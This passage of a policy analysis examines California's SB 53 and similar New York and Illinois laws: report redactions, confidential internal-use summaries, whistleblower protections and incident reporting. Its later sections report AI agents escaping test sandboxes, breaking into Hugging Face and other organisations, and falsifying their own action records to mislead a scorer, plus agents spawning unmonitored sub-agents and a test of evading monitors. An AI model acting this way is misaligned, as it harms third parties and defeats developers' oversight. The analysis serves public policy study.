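Anthropic gave the full text to METR, an evaluation nonprofit. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) assesses the scope of the redactions, the reasons given for them, how they balance company and public interests, and whether the missing text affected any of METR's disagreements with Anthropic. METR concluded that publishing the five redacted passages would do Anthropic some harm without significantly improving public understanding of the risk, although Anthropic could have released part of one passage with little harm. It also found that one passage labelled as intellectual property contained none and was only commercially sensitive. In a document governed by SB 53, that redaction would be hard to defend unless the passage qualified as a trade secret.

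A footnote marks a redaction in an important part of Anthropic's argument, where it reasons that Opus 4.6 is similar enough to its predecessor, Opus 4.5, for experience with the older model to be informative. METR, which had learned more about the changes in scale and training through private correspondence, thought they were too large for the comparison to give strong reassurance, though it rated the disagreement as minor. The public can read both conclusions but not the training details behind the disagreement.

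METR also learned of information that Anthropic had left out without marking it as redacted. One of Anthropic's tests, SHADE-Arena, measures whether a model can complete a hidden side task without a monitor noticing. Anthropic reported a success rate of 18% for Opus 4.6, then told METR privately that the experiments had methodological problems and that the true figure was probably lower. The report's section on the test does not mention these problems. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to update the public version to match a revised draft from March. But METR did not review whether Anthropic should have published what it disclosed only in correspondence, so its favourable verdict covers only the marked redactions.

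Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), also published in February, contains a larger redaction. Anthropic removed an entire appendix, including its title, citing public safety, so readers cannot tell what it was about. Under SB 53, Anthropic would have to argue that naming the subject was dangerous.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report withheld specific security weaknesses. As rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) explains, Anthropic wanted to keep them out of search indexes and training data, where a later model might pick them up. Anthropic also removed its entire account of one incident. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Claude had access to the missing account, and Anthropic published Claude's criticism that the report could have included a more abstract version. Anthropic deserves credit for printing the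 objection, though a company's own model is not an independent reviewer.

Outside reviewers do not automatically see redacted passages. Williams and Freund explain that version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy requires outside review only if a model is "highly capable" and Anthropic itself considers the report "significantly redacted". The Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested a review of the August report, but The Next Web reported that it had not.

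Anthropic did publish some unflattering material in August, including a section about an employee whose AI use was neither logged nor covered by automated monitoring. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources, and the agent started other agents that ran without permission checks. A company intent on hiding its failures would probably have left that out. Still, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that trusting Anthropic's report means assuming the company did not silently omit something worse.

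### Safety against comparison

Publishing some details would help attackers. According to rud.is, a METR employee spent three weeks in February and March trying to defeat Anthropic's safeguards and found several new vulnerabilities, only some of which have been fixed. Publishing the unfixed ones would show people how to get past those safeguards. Naming the step in weapons production where a model helps most would tell a would-be weapons maker what to ask it. Although rud.is considers the omission of these vulnerabilities a notable gap in transparency, it calls Anthropic's decision to leave them out reasonable.

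These redactions keep outsiders from comparing developers' security. Two developers might each write that they had found serious weaknesses and fixed most of them, and a reader could not tell whose were worse. Readers could usually make the comparison without the dangerous details if they had the number of weaknesses, a rating of their severity and the time taken to fix them, just as they need the success rates and the threshold from the invented toxin test but not the toxin. Narrow redactions that keep these figures therefore take little away from readers. Removing a whole appendix or incident takes away much more, and it is harder to justify hiding every sentence of it on security grounds.

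### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois have copied California's grounds for redaction almost word for word. New York finalized its law, the RAISE Act, in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois followed in July, and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes its law as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of frontier developers.

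| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties a year later |
| What the framework must describe | How the company "approaches" ten matters | "In detail" how it "handles" them | Same as California |
| Summaries in release reports | Any format | Any format | Machine-readable |
| Independent reader of unredacted text | None | None | Yearly auditor |
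| Retention of redacted text | Five years | Five years | Five years; for audit reports, as long as a frontier model is deployed plus five years |

The words "in detail" in New York's law, reproduced in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*, give the state's Attorney General an argument against vague frameworks that California's Attorney General lacks. The words don't apply to release reports, where New York also accepts summaries. New York dropped a longer retention rule. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) describes an earlier version that required developers to keep the full safety protocol while the model was deployed and for five years afterward, and to send state agencies a copy, which could itself be redacted.

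The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* goes further by giving an auditor access to the unredacted version of everything a large developer publishes under the act. The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer and cannot be paid based on the findings. The auditor checks the section that contains the redaction rule, so unnecessary redactions could count as a breach to report. The auditor also has a right to other materials reasonably needed for the audit, which could include assessments left out of a summary. The developer may forbid note-taking and copying and require the auditor to read the documents on the developer's premises.

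The developer then redacts the audit report before publishing it and sending it to the state. DLA Piper (2026) reads the Illinois rule as leaving those redactions to the developer's discretion, although the statute uses the word "necessary". If the auditor complained of excessive redaction, the developer could try to redact the complaint, but would have to justify that on one of the same five grounds.

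Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) predicts that the California, New York and Illinois laws will work as a single national standard in practice, because developers operate in all three states. A developer that writes one framework for all three would have to make it as detailed as New York requires, and Californians would read the same text. They will also be able to read redacted versions of the Illinois audit reports, which developers must publish on their websites.

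## Confidential reports to the state

Release reports cover only models that a company makes available to others. A company may use a model in its own research for months before release, or never release it. To address the risks of internal use, SB 53 requires large frontier developers to send Cal OES a confidential internal-use summary. In its September 2025 analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called this requirement particularly important because the most serious risks may emerge well before release.

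### From the company to Cal OES

Suppose a large developer has an unreleased model that writes much of its training code. The safety team tests whether the model could slip a hidden flaw past the engineers who review that code, and judges the risk low. The company must then send Cal OES a summary of the assessment. It can file through the online portal that Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* offers for two kinds of confidential report: critical safety incidents and these periodic summaries. Before the portal opened, companies had to rely on contact details on the Cal OES website, according to the lawyers Gray and Noveroske. Only staff with a specific need to know may read the summary, and journalists have no right to a copy.

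SB 53 leaves much of what a company reports up to the company. It must summarise "any assessment", so a company that made no assessment would have nothing to summarise. How many assessments a company makes depends on what it promised in its safety framework. OpenAI's governance framework covers internally used models only "in some cases", so OpenAI may owe the state fewer summaries than a company that promised more.

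A company can also replace the three-month interval with another "reasonable schedule". The statute doesn't define "reasonable" or give Cal OES an express power to reject a schedule. It lists four items that an incident report must contain, but none for an internal-use summary.

SB 53 gives the state few duties once a summary arrives. It requires Cal OES to review developers' incident reports but not their internal-use summaries. It also lets Cal OES and the Attorney General share incident reports and employee reports with the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but that provision doesn't cover the summaries. Cal OES might still find a legal way to share one, for example by treating an outside official as someone with a need to know. Only the Attorney General can sue over a missing or misleading summary, but the Attorney General does not automatically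 receive a copy.

The ban on materially false or misleading statements applies to confidential documents as well as published ones, and a large developer that fails to send a compliant summary faces a penalty of up to $1 million. The right to redact applies only to documents that a developer publishes, so it does not let a company black out parts of what it sends to Cal OES. A company can still leave out detail, because the law requires only a summary.

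### How the summaries became confidential

An earlier version of the bill, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection considered in July 2025, would have required developers to publish these assessments online.

| | Bill in July 2025 | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| What the company provides | Any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | A summary of any such assessment |
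| Who can read it | Anyone, on the company's website | Cal OES staff with a need to know |
| Schedule | Chosen by the company and stated in days in its published safety protocol | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule that the company gives Cal OES in writing |
| Sensitive details | The company may redact them but must describe and justify the redaction | The company may leave them out of the summary |

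A LexBlog summary written after the committee's vote on 16 July still listed the duty to publish. LegiScan's *CA SB53* shows later amendments on 17 July, 2 September and 5 September. The change probably came on 5 September, because an Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysis of the 2 September text still has incident reports going to the Attorney General and does not mention Cal OES.

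At a hearing on 11 September, Senator Wiener announced that companies would send their internal-use assessments confidentially to Cal OES instead of reporting them publicly, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). Adam Billen of Encode, a sponsor of the bill, said the final amendments came from negotiations with the Governor's administration and other interested parties. No member asked about the internal-use change, and the committee passed the bill by 12 votes to 1. Its staff had warned that the amendments were printed late the previous week, so some advocates might not have had time to update their positions.

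California's constitution requires the Legislature to justify any law that limits public access to official records. In section 6 of SB 53, the Legislature explains that incident reports, internal-use assessments and employee reports may contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

That is a good reason to withhold some of the contents. An assessment might describe how a model nearly got past the company's monitoring, and publishing the method could help someone repeat it. But the July bill already let companies redact such passages. The Legislature's finding doesn't explain why the public couldn't read the rest, and it is even less relevant to whether the public may know which companies filed. Wiener gave another reason at the hearing. When a member asked whether the bill would stifle innovation, he cited the confidential route and trade-secret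 redactions as protections for companies.

Secrecy may also make companies more candid. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, cite a warning from METR that pressure to publish could discourage developers from examining their own practices too closely. SB 53 covers only the assessments a company chooses to make, so a company required to publish them could avoid bad publicity by assessing less. But a company that writes only for a few officials has less reason to fear that a rival or a specialist will spot a weak argument. Outsiders can't tell which effect is stronger because they see none of the summaries.

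### What the public can see

The public knows that companies must file these reports, but not who filed, how often, or what they found. Each company also describes in its framework how it handles internal use, but the descriptions differ too much to rank.

Cal OES's page about the law doesn't list the number of filings or the names of filers. Outsiders also can't work out how many filings to expect. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* identified OpenAI as the only publicly known large frontier developer in late January 2026. By then, Anthropic and xAI had also published frameworks they presented as their response to SB 53, so the state might have been expecting one summary that spring or several. Outsiders would not have known if a company missed its first deadline.

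The public also can't easily find out when a developer's reports are due. Under the July bill, each company would have published its reporting schedule, so readers could have noticed a late report. Now companies send the schedule to Cal OES in writing instead. One developer could send twelve pages every quarter and another a single paragraph once a year, and the public could not tell the difference.

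The public-records exemption covers "a report of assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use". A letter that only sets a schedule, or a log of filing dates, is arguably not such a report. Someone could request those records, though Cal OES might refuse on other grounds. Cal OES could also publish a list of filers and dates. The list would reveal nothing about a company's security, and it would let outsiders notice when a company stopped filing.

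The confidentiality rules bind the state, not the companies, so a developer may publish its own summary. Anthropic's voluntary risk reports already cover some of the same topics. But Anthropic decides what goes into them, and comparing it with OpenAI or Google would require similar reports from those companies.

### What companies could publish

In April 2026, Charnock and colleagues described what such a report might contain. They define an internally deployed model as one that a developer uses for tasks that shape its research or infrastructure, such as writing training code, generating training data or evaluating other models. The definition includes models that customers can also use. SB 53 likewise covers a company's internal use of its own models, whether or not the company has released them.

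They propose questions in four categories. As a general rule, they recommend giving the public high-level or redacted summaries, and giving regulators and trusted outside evaluators the sensitive details.

| Category | For the public | For regulators or trusted third parties |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Scores on tests of AI research and programming; how internal models relate to released ones, after a short delay if necessary | Detailed figures on computing power devoted to internal models |
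| Use | Kinds of task, such as coding or generating training data | The specific processes that use the models, and how independently the models work |
| Safeguards | Alignment training methods; a general account of monitoring | Details of monitors, stress tests and security measures that could help an attacker |
| Governance | A summary of the rules on internal use and how the company reviews them | Which employees have access; details of audits |

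The division between public and confidential information depends on the harm that disclosure could cause. A description of how a company trains a model to behave well seldom reveals a weakness, but a description of a particular monitor may help someone evade it. Detailed figures on computing power pose a different risk, because a rival that saw a company had moved much of its computing power to internal research might speed up its own work.

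Charnock and colleagues accept that answering every question would be costly for companies, so they choose four that they think offer large benefits at low risk:

- which worrying behaviours the company monitors, and what it plans to do if it sees them;
- how far internal models' abilities differ from those of public models in relevant areas;
- what safeguards apply to internal models;
- what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and by what method.

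Only the last of these would be answered with a number. The other three answers would be prose in each company's own terms, like the safety frameworks. The number would be the most useful for comparing companies, but they would have to agree on what counts as a change. A developer that counted every automatic formatting edit would report a much lower share of changes reviewed by humans than one that counted only substantial edits, even if their engineers were equally careful.

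Charnock and colleagues propose a report every 90 days, or sooner if a company's internal use changes significantly. They prefer this to a section in each system card because a company's research continues between releases. To save effort, a developer could start from the confidential summary it already sends to California and redact the sensitive parts. A developer that did this would voluntarily be doing much of what the July bill would have required.

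Charnock and colleagues admit that a reader can't easily verify such a report, and that a developer could understate its risks. Still, they think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because the published frameworks form a written record that would help regulators confront a company whose safety claims later proved false or incomplete.

The argument is stronger for public reports than for the confidential summaries. A framework describes a company's method, while a summary describes what the company found. If a company follows its method but plays down the result, a reader with both documents may see no contradiction. Exposing the problem would take the underlying assessment, an inside source or an accident. A company that fears state intervention also has a motive to play down an alarming result. The $1 million penalty adds some deterrence, but it is at most 0.2% of any large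 frontier developer's annual revenue.

Direct access gives outsiders better evidence. Charnock and colleagues note that, after they submitted their paper, METR published an assessment for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let it use their most capable internal models. It was the first assessment of risk from internal use to cover several companies. SB 53 did not require any of them to take part.

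### Reports from employees

Employees can tell the state things that a company leaves out of its summaries. SB 53 forbids a developer to punish "covered employees" for reporting a danger from catastrophic risk or a breach of the law to the Attorney General or another permitted recipient. Covered employees are those responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents. They need reasonable cause to believe that their information shows such a danger or breach, but they are protected even if they turn out to be wrong.

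Other employees have narrower protection. The Institute for Law & AI explains that California's general whistleblower statute protects any employee who reports a violation of law, including a breach of SB 53, to a government agency. A sales engineer who learned that the company had skipped an assessment promised in its framework would be protected for reporting it to a government agency. The engineer would not clearly be protected for reporting a dangerous model if the company had broken no rule.

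It is also unclear which employees are covered. The institute thinks the definition could include anyone with some responsibility for information security, since theft of model weights is one kind of critical safety incident. A narrower reading would cover only the safety team, or only the part of it that works on catastrophic risks. Employees may not know whether they are covered until a court decides.

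Late amendments narrowed this protection too. The July bill covered all employees and extended similar protection to outside firms that help a developer assess catastrophic risk. Winshell's investigation for the San Francisco Public Press found that changes made between 2 and 5 September limited the protection for employees to safety staff. The committee's list of recent amendments included the removal of contractors but not this restriction, though its analysis gave the new definition elsewhere.

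The amendments also narrowed what a covered employee can report. The July bill protected anyone who reported that a developer's activities posed a catastrophic risk. The enacted law requires a "specific and substantial danger" resulting from such a risk. It also requires the harm to come from a single incident, while the July bill included a "scheme, or course of conduct". The amendments broadened the definition in one respect, lowering the threshold from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50. The Institute for Law & AI points out that a risk of 49 deaths would still not qualify. It notes that an employee in New York can be protected for reporting a significant danger to one person.

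Under SB 53, covered employees can report a danger from catastrophic risk before anyone is hurt, because the statute defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk. Winshell's article is therefore wrong to list the law, in a table comparing whistleblower laws, as giving no protection before harm occurs. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident do require harm, but that list determines which employees are covered, not what they may report. The better criticism is that an employee must judge whether an uncertain danger could reach such a high threshold, and may stay silent if the answer isn't clear.

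Sunny Gandhi of Encode defended the restrictions to the San Francisco Public Press. He said companies feared bad publicity and the exposure of trade secrets, and that covering too many people would increase unfair use of the protections. These are weak reasons for excluding employees who report to the Attorney General, since SB 53 keeps those reports out of public records. They are somewhat stronger for contractors, who may work for several rival companies. The newspaper asked Wiener's office who had sought the changes, and a spokesperson said the office could not answer.

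Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, credits the law with giving employees a secure way to raise concerns and making employers post notices of their rights. Large developers must send a monthly update on the investigation to anyone who uses their anonymous reporting line. An employee who sues over retaliation must show that a protected report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. The Institute for Law & AI contrasts these remedies with the state's fine for retaliation, which is at most $10,000 per violation.

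The institute also finds it unclear what happens after a report is made. The Attorney General can sue over a breach of SB 53 but has no clear mandate to act when a company's conduct is dangerous but legal. The public sees none of this process unless the Attorney General brings a case. SB 53 also does not list journalists among the people covered employees can safely speak to.

### The annual reports

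Cal OES and the Attorney General will each write an anonymised yearly report for the Legislature and the Governor. Cal OES will cover the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, and the Attorney General will cover reviewed reports from covered employees. Both must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and the Attorney General must also protect employees' confidentiality.

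Neither report had appeared by early December 2026, and neither was due. The duty to report begins on 1 January 2027, but SB 53 doesn't set a deadline for the first report. It also doesn't expressly require either office to publish its report, although the Assembly committee's analysis described the reports as public summaries.

The totals will be hard to use for comparing companies. Suppose four developers send Cal OES a total of six incident reports in a year. The table shows three of the 84 ways those reports could be divided among the developers.

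| | Company A | Company B | Company C | Company D | Total the state reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First case | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Second case | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Third case | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 6 |

Company A has the most reports in the first case and the fewest in the second, but legislators would read the same total. A change from year to year is no easier to interpret. The total could rise to nine because one company became careless, another started looking harder for problems, or a fifth began training its first frontier model.

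Naming the companies would help the public compare them, but it would not show which was safest. As with published test results, a careful developer could look worse because it finds more problems, and a developer with more users has more chances for something to go wrong.

With so few companies, competitors could learn more from the totals than the public could, unless Cal OES mixed in reports from members of the public. If only two developers file, each can subtract its own reports from the total and learn exactly how many the other sent. If three file, each can work out the combined number for the other two. The state may respond by removing detail, which would make the figures even less useful to legislators.

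The Attorney General's total will count reports from covered employees, so it might omit a warning from an engineer outside that group, even one about a breach of SB 53. A low number could mean that companies are behaving well, that few people qualify as covered employees, or that employees are afraid to report.

Cal OES could still publish how many reported incidents involved internal use, since each report must state whether the incident did. Outsiders have no other way to get that number, and it would be the first official figure on harm or deception linked to models that companies use themselves. It could easily be zero, because few events meet the law's definition of a critical safety incident.

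## Incident reporting and the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

SB 53 requires every frontier developer to file incident reports, which cover events that have already happened, while internal-use summaries cover risks that a company has assessed in advance. In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems, and a California official told legislators that the event fell below the law's threshold.

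### What counts as a critical safety incident

The California Legislature defined a critical safety incident as any of four events:

1. someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or takes them, and death or bodily injury results;
2. a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
3. loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury;
4. a frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour.

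One injured person is enough for an incident to count as the first or third kind. The second kind requires harm on the scale of a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage, and the fourth requires no harm.

A developer must report an incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. The report must give the date, why the event qualifies as an incident, a short description, and whether it involved internal use. The developer may amend the report if it learns more. Cal OES must review reports from developers but need not review those from members of the public.

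If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, SB 53 gives the developer 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police or a public safety agency. This duty applies only to events that already qualify as critical safety incidents. Suppose a model escapes into a hospital's network and could shut down equipment at any moment. Until someone is hurt, the event doesn't meet the third definition, so the 24-hour deadline doesn't apply unless the model deceived its developer along the way. Other laws might still require a warning.

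### The attack

Hugging Face is a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. On 21 July, in its first public statement about the attack, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its models had attacked the platform during an internal test of their hacking ability. OpenAI had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities, and had meant to keep the models off the open internet. They reached it anyway and broke into Hugging Face's systems to get help passing the test.

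A technical report OpenAI published on 26 August shows that the trouble began two months before the attack. The models were running as agents, which carry out long tasks on their own with software tools.

| Date (2026) | What happened, according to OpenAI |
|---|---|
| May | Agents in training runs begin leaving one another messages on an internal service. Around 26 May some reach the internet through it, and an internal team notices. |
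| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff on call advise that the test does not need to stop. |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken over the internal service and shut it down. Hacking tests resume on 7 July. |
| 8–13 July | Agents reach the internet again and, from 11 July, compromise parts of Hugging Face. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion. |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to link the intrusion to its own test. |
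| 21 July | OpenAI goes public. |

According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI's agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data, and nobody has reported a death or injury.

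### Why officials saw no duty to report

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, discussed the attack at an Assembly hearing on 10 August. According to CalMatters's transcript, he said that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold" and that the recent disclosures had been voluntary. He did not specify which threshold, and the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, listed several in reply, including computing power, revenue, deaths and damage.

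If Snow meant computing power, the reporting duty would not apply at all, because it covers only frontier models. Outsiders cannot check whether the two models involved used enough to qualify, because OpenAI has not given a figure for the computing power used to train either one. Its technical report describes the unreleased model, which did most of the damage, as "comparable in scale" to the other, GPT-5.6 Sol. Snow more likely meant the definition of an incident, which is how Pho (2026) understood him in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

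Three of the four definitions clearly don't fit. The first and third don't apply because nobody was hurt, regardless of whether the agents accessed any model weights or how complete the loss of control was.

The attack was too small to meet the second definition. It was the right kind of event, since SB 53's list of catastrophic risks includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control. Stolen data can also count towards the damage, because the law's definition of property includes intangible property. But no one has suggested that Hugging Face's losses approached $1 billion.

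### The deception definition

Most public accounts left out the fourth definition or dismissed it quickly. The California Assembly's background paper for the hearing, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), summarised reportable incidents as those resulting in death, injury or more than $1 billion in damage. The public broadcaster KQED gave a similar summary in *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, and added that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

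That overstates the exclusion, which covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception of the developer. OpenAI's test measured whether models could find and exploit flaws in software they had been assigned. It was not designed to test whether they would deceive OpenAI, which called their actions unintended. The exclusion would be even harder to apply to the events of May, which took place in training runs.

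The evidence of deception comes from an outside investigation by METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the records the investigators examined contained some successful falsification, all of it small-scale.

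Whether this meets the fourth definition depends on three things:

- **Was the deception aimed at the developer?** The agents wanted to mislead the automated scorer that marked the test, because they expected it to check whether they had cheated. OpenAI ran the scorer, so misleading it arguably means misleading OpenAI. But a company could say that trying to get a better mark is different from hiding from its overseers.
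- **Did it subvert controls or monitoring?** OpenAI had apparently never built the check that the agents feared. On the other hand, records of what agents do are also what a developer relies on to monitor them, so falsifying them weakens monitoring whatever the motive.
- **Did it demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk?** OpenAI called the attack "unprecedented" and wrote that it showed models' theoretical hacking abilities applied in the real world. The deception itself was minor, however, and the law asks about the manner of the deception rather than the severity of the attack that accompanied it.

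OpenAI's best defence is the last of these. It is worrying that hundreds of agents joined an attack they recognised as outside their task, and that some of them doctored their records, but it would take several more steps to cause 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A court could decide either way. Since a report is confidential and the penalty for wrongly withholding one can reach $1 million, a cautious company would probably have filed.

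Snow also spoke 16 days before the investigators published their findings, so the public evidence for the fourth definition did not yet exist. Cal OES later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That was a reasonable general point, but it didn't settle whether this incident was reportable.

The deadline would have been disputed too. A developer has 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. Counting from 20 July, when OpenAI linked its models to the attack, a report would have been due by 4 August. But OpenAI may not have known about the falsified records until later, and the law doesn't specify how much a developer has to know before it has "discovered" a deception.

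### How the definition came to require harm

Legislators added the harm requirement late in the bill's passage. According to a September 2025 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, they narrowed SB 53 to address opposition, in part by limiting some categories of critical safety incident to those that "actually result in harm".

The analysis doesn't name the categories, but the enacted text suggests they were the first and third, which both require death or bodily injury. Without that condition, developers would have to report any theft of model weights and any loss of control of a frontier model, which would almost certainly have included the Hugging Face attack. As the law stands, if a foreign intelligence service copied a frontier model's weights, the developer would not have to report it as a critical safety incident unless someone was hurt as a result.

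It isn't clear who asked for this change. Two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed the bill outright, and three others opposed it unless it was amended. Senator Wiener held discussions with one of those three, TechNet, according to the San Francisco Public Press. Anthropic supported the bill and gave technical assistance.

There are fair arguments for requiring harm. A company and the state can usually agree on whether an injury occurred, whereas SB 53 does not define "loss of control". At the August hearing, OpenAI's witness John Lindsay said the term had technical and legal meanings, and that the company considered factors such as whether a model was pursuing the objective it had been given and whether humans could contain it. Based on the first factor, OpenAI could argue that it never lost control, because the agents were trying to pass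 the test it had set them. A broad definition could also require companies to report every agent that ignored an instruction, and Cal OES might struggle to pick out the serious cases.

Because the duty to report an incident begins when a company discovers it, the duty may also discourage companies from looking. Anthropic found its own incidents only because it chose to search its records. Wijk and colleagues similarly worried that a critical report might deter developers from inviting outside investigators after future incidents. That worry applies less to reports to Cal OES, which stay confidential.

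The case against the harm requirement rests on the Legislature's own finding in SB 53 that timely reports keep public authorities informed of "ongoing and emerging risks". If three of the four kinds of incident require someone to have been hurt, or a catastrophe to have happened, most reports will arrive too late to warn anyone about emerging risks. Bauer-Kahan said at the hearing that the law left "gaping holes" in what the state could learn about a serious cyberattack that caused less than $1 billion in damage.

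The dates of the attack support her. An internal team at OpenAI saw agents reaching the internet around 26 May. If that had been reportable, OpenAI would have had to tell Cal OES by about 10 June, a month before the attack on Hugging Face. If the duty had started only with the alert of 27 June, the deadline would have been 12 July, when the attack was already under way. Even an early report might have changed little, since SB 53 does not give Cal OES an express power to stop a test, though an official could have asked why the test was still running.

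### What the three companies disclosed

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. Anthropic found three incidents, involving six runs, in which a model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. In each case Anthropic had told the model that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which provided the test environment.

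Meta followed with a short statement on 5 August. Meta blamed a configuration error by Irregular and said its model had "exploited a security vulnerability in a third-party service", according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Irregular replied that this was the same problem Anthropic had already disclosed and that the model had not escaped from a sealed environment.

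| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it happened | 8–13 July | Earliest incidents in April | Not reported |
| When the company found out | 20 July | 23–24 July | Not reported |
| When it told the public | 21 July | 30 July | 5 August |
| Models | GPT-5.6 Sol and an unnamed research model | Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an unnamed research model | Not named by Meta |
| Organisations affected | Hugging Face, and accounts on other services | Three, unnamed | One, unnamed |
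| Test runs reviewed | No total | 141,006 | Not reported |
| Outside investigation | METR and Redwood Research, published in August | In discussion with METR at the time | Not reported |

OpenAI went public one day after making the connection, but Hugging Face had already reported the intrusion. On 24 July, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reported growing calls for a fuller account. Later that month, Hugging Face published a 23-page report on the attack, while OpenAI added seven bullet points to its original post (Fortune, 2026).

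OpenAI's account also changed over time. Its first statement called one of the models a "pre-release model", but a week later OpenAI said it had never intended to release it. The first statement gave the motive as stealing the test's answers, whereas Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. The statement also left out the warning signs of May and June. At the Black Hat security conference in early August, OpenAI described earlier incidents from training, and it gave a dated account in its technical report later that month. A report filed within 15 days might have contained the same gaps, so the option to amend it matters.

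Anthropic published the results a week after starting its review. Two of the three organisations had not noticed the intrusions before Anthropic contacted them, and the third had not yet responded. Anthropic disclosed unflattering details, including that Claude Opus 4.7 continued its attack after recognising that the target was real, and took credentials and reached several hundred rows of live data. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. The newest model stopped once it realised that its target was real. Anthropic treated this as encouraging but cautioned that three incidents were too few to draw conclusions from.

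Meta revealed the least. SiliconANGLE's *Meta’s Muse Spark 1.1 hacked an external organization during cybersecurity test* (2026) pointed out that the company did not name the model. Mann named it in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, and Mann's unnamed sources also said that it had changed the other company's internal systems. The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta that the disclosure raised fundamental questions about how it contains and monitors its models, and about who had authorised weaker safeguards during the test.

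Readers can compare the dates of the three announcements but little else. Only Anthropic's figures give a rate, about one run in 23,500. OpenAI's closest equivalent is the 700 agents that joined the attack, out of the tens of thousands that Wijk and colleagues say OpenAI launched. But those agents were cooperating in a single attack, while Anthropic's six runs were separate attempts, so comparing that share with Anthropic's rate is little help in judging which company's models are safer. Anthropic also counted only runs in which a model could have reached the internet. Including runs that were properly sealed off would have lowered the rate.

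Companies that searched less carefully would have less to disclose, so a lack of reports doesn't prove that a company had no incidents. KQED made this point in July about several developers that had reported no such events, including Meta, which disclosed one about two weeks later. Pho wrote that Reuters linked OpenAI in September to a previously undisclosed incident in May, in which agents had hijacked a German website.

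Still, the public learned far more from these announcements than it would have under SB 53. If all three companies had been required to report, each would have sent Cal OES four items in confidence, and the public would eventually have seen at most an anonymised total. Bauer-Kahan said at the hearing that the voluntary disclosures were probably more helpful to the state than what it would get under SB 53. However, a company can stop making voluntary disclosures. California requires companies that suffer a data breach to disclose it, but, as KQED noted, no comparable public duty applies to a company whose model carries out the break-in.

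### Proposals to change the definition

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was the first major AI company to call for changes. OpenAI wants the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for potential serious incidents. OpenAI would define these as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. It also wants stronger protection against models that get around a developer's internal security.

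This wording would fit the attack on Hugging Face and at least the most serious of Anthropic's incidents, and probably Meta's too, if the model reached confidential information. Unlike the present definition, it covers conduct that only "could" do damage, so a company would not have to wait for an injury before reporting.

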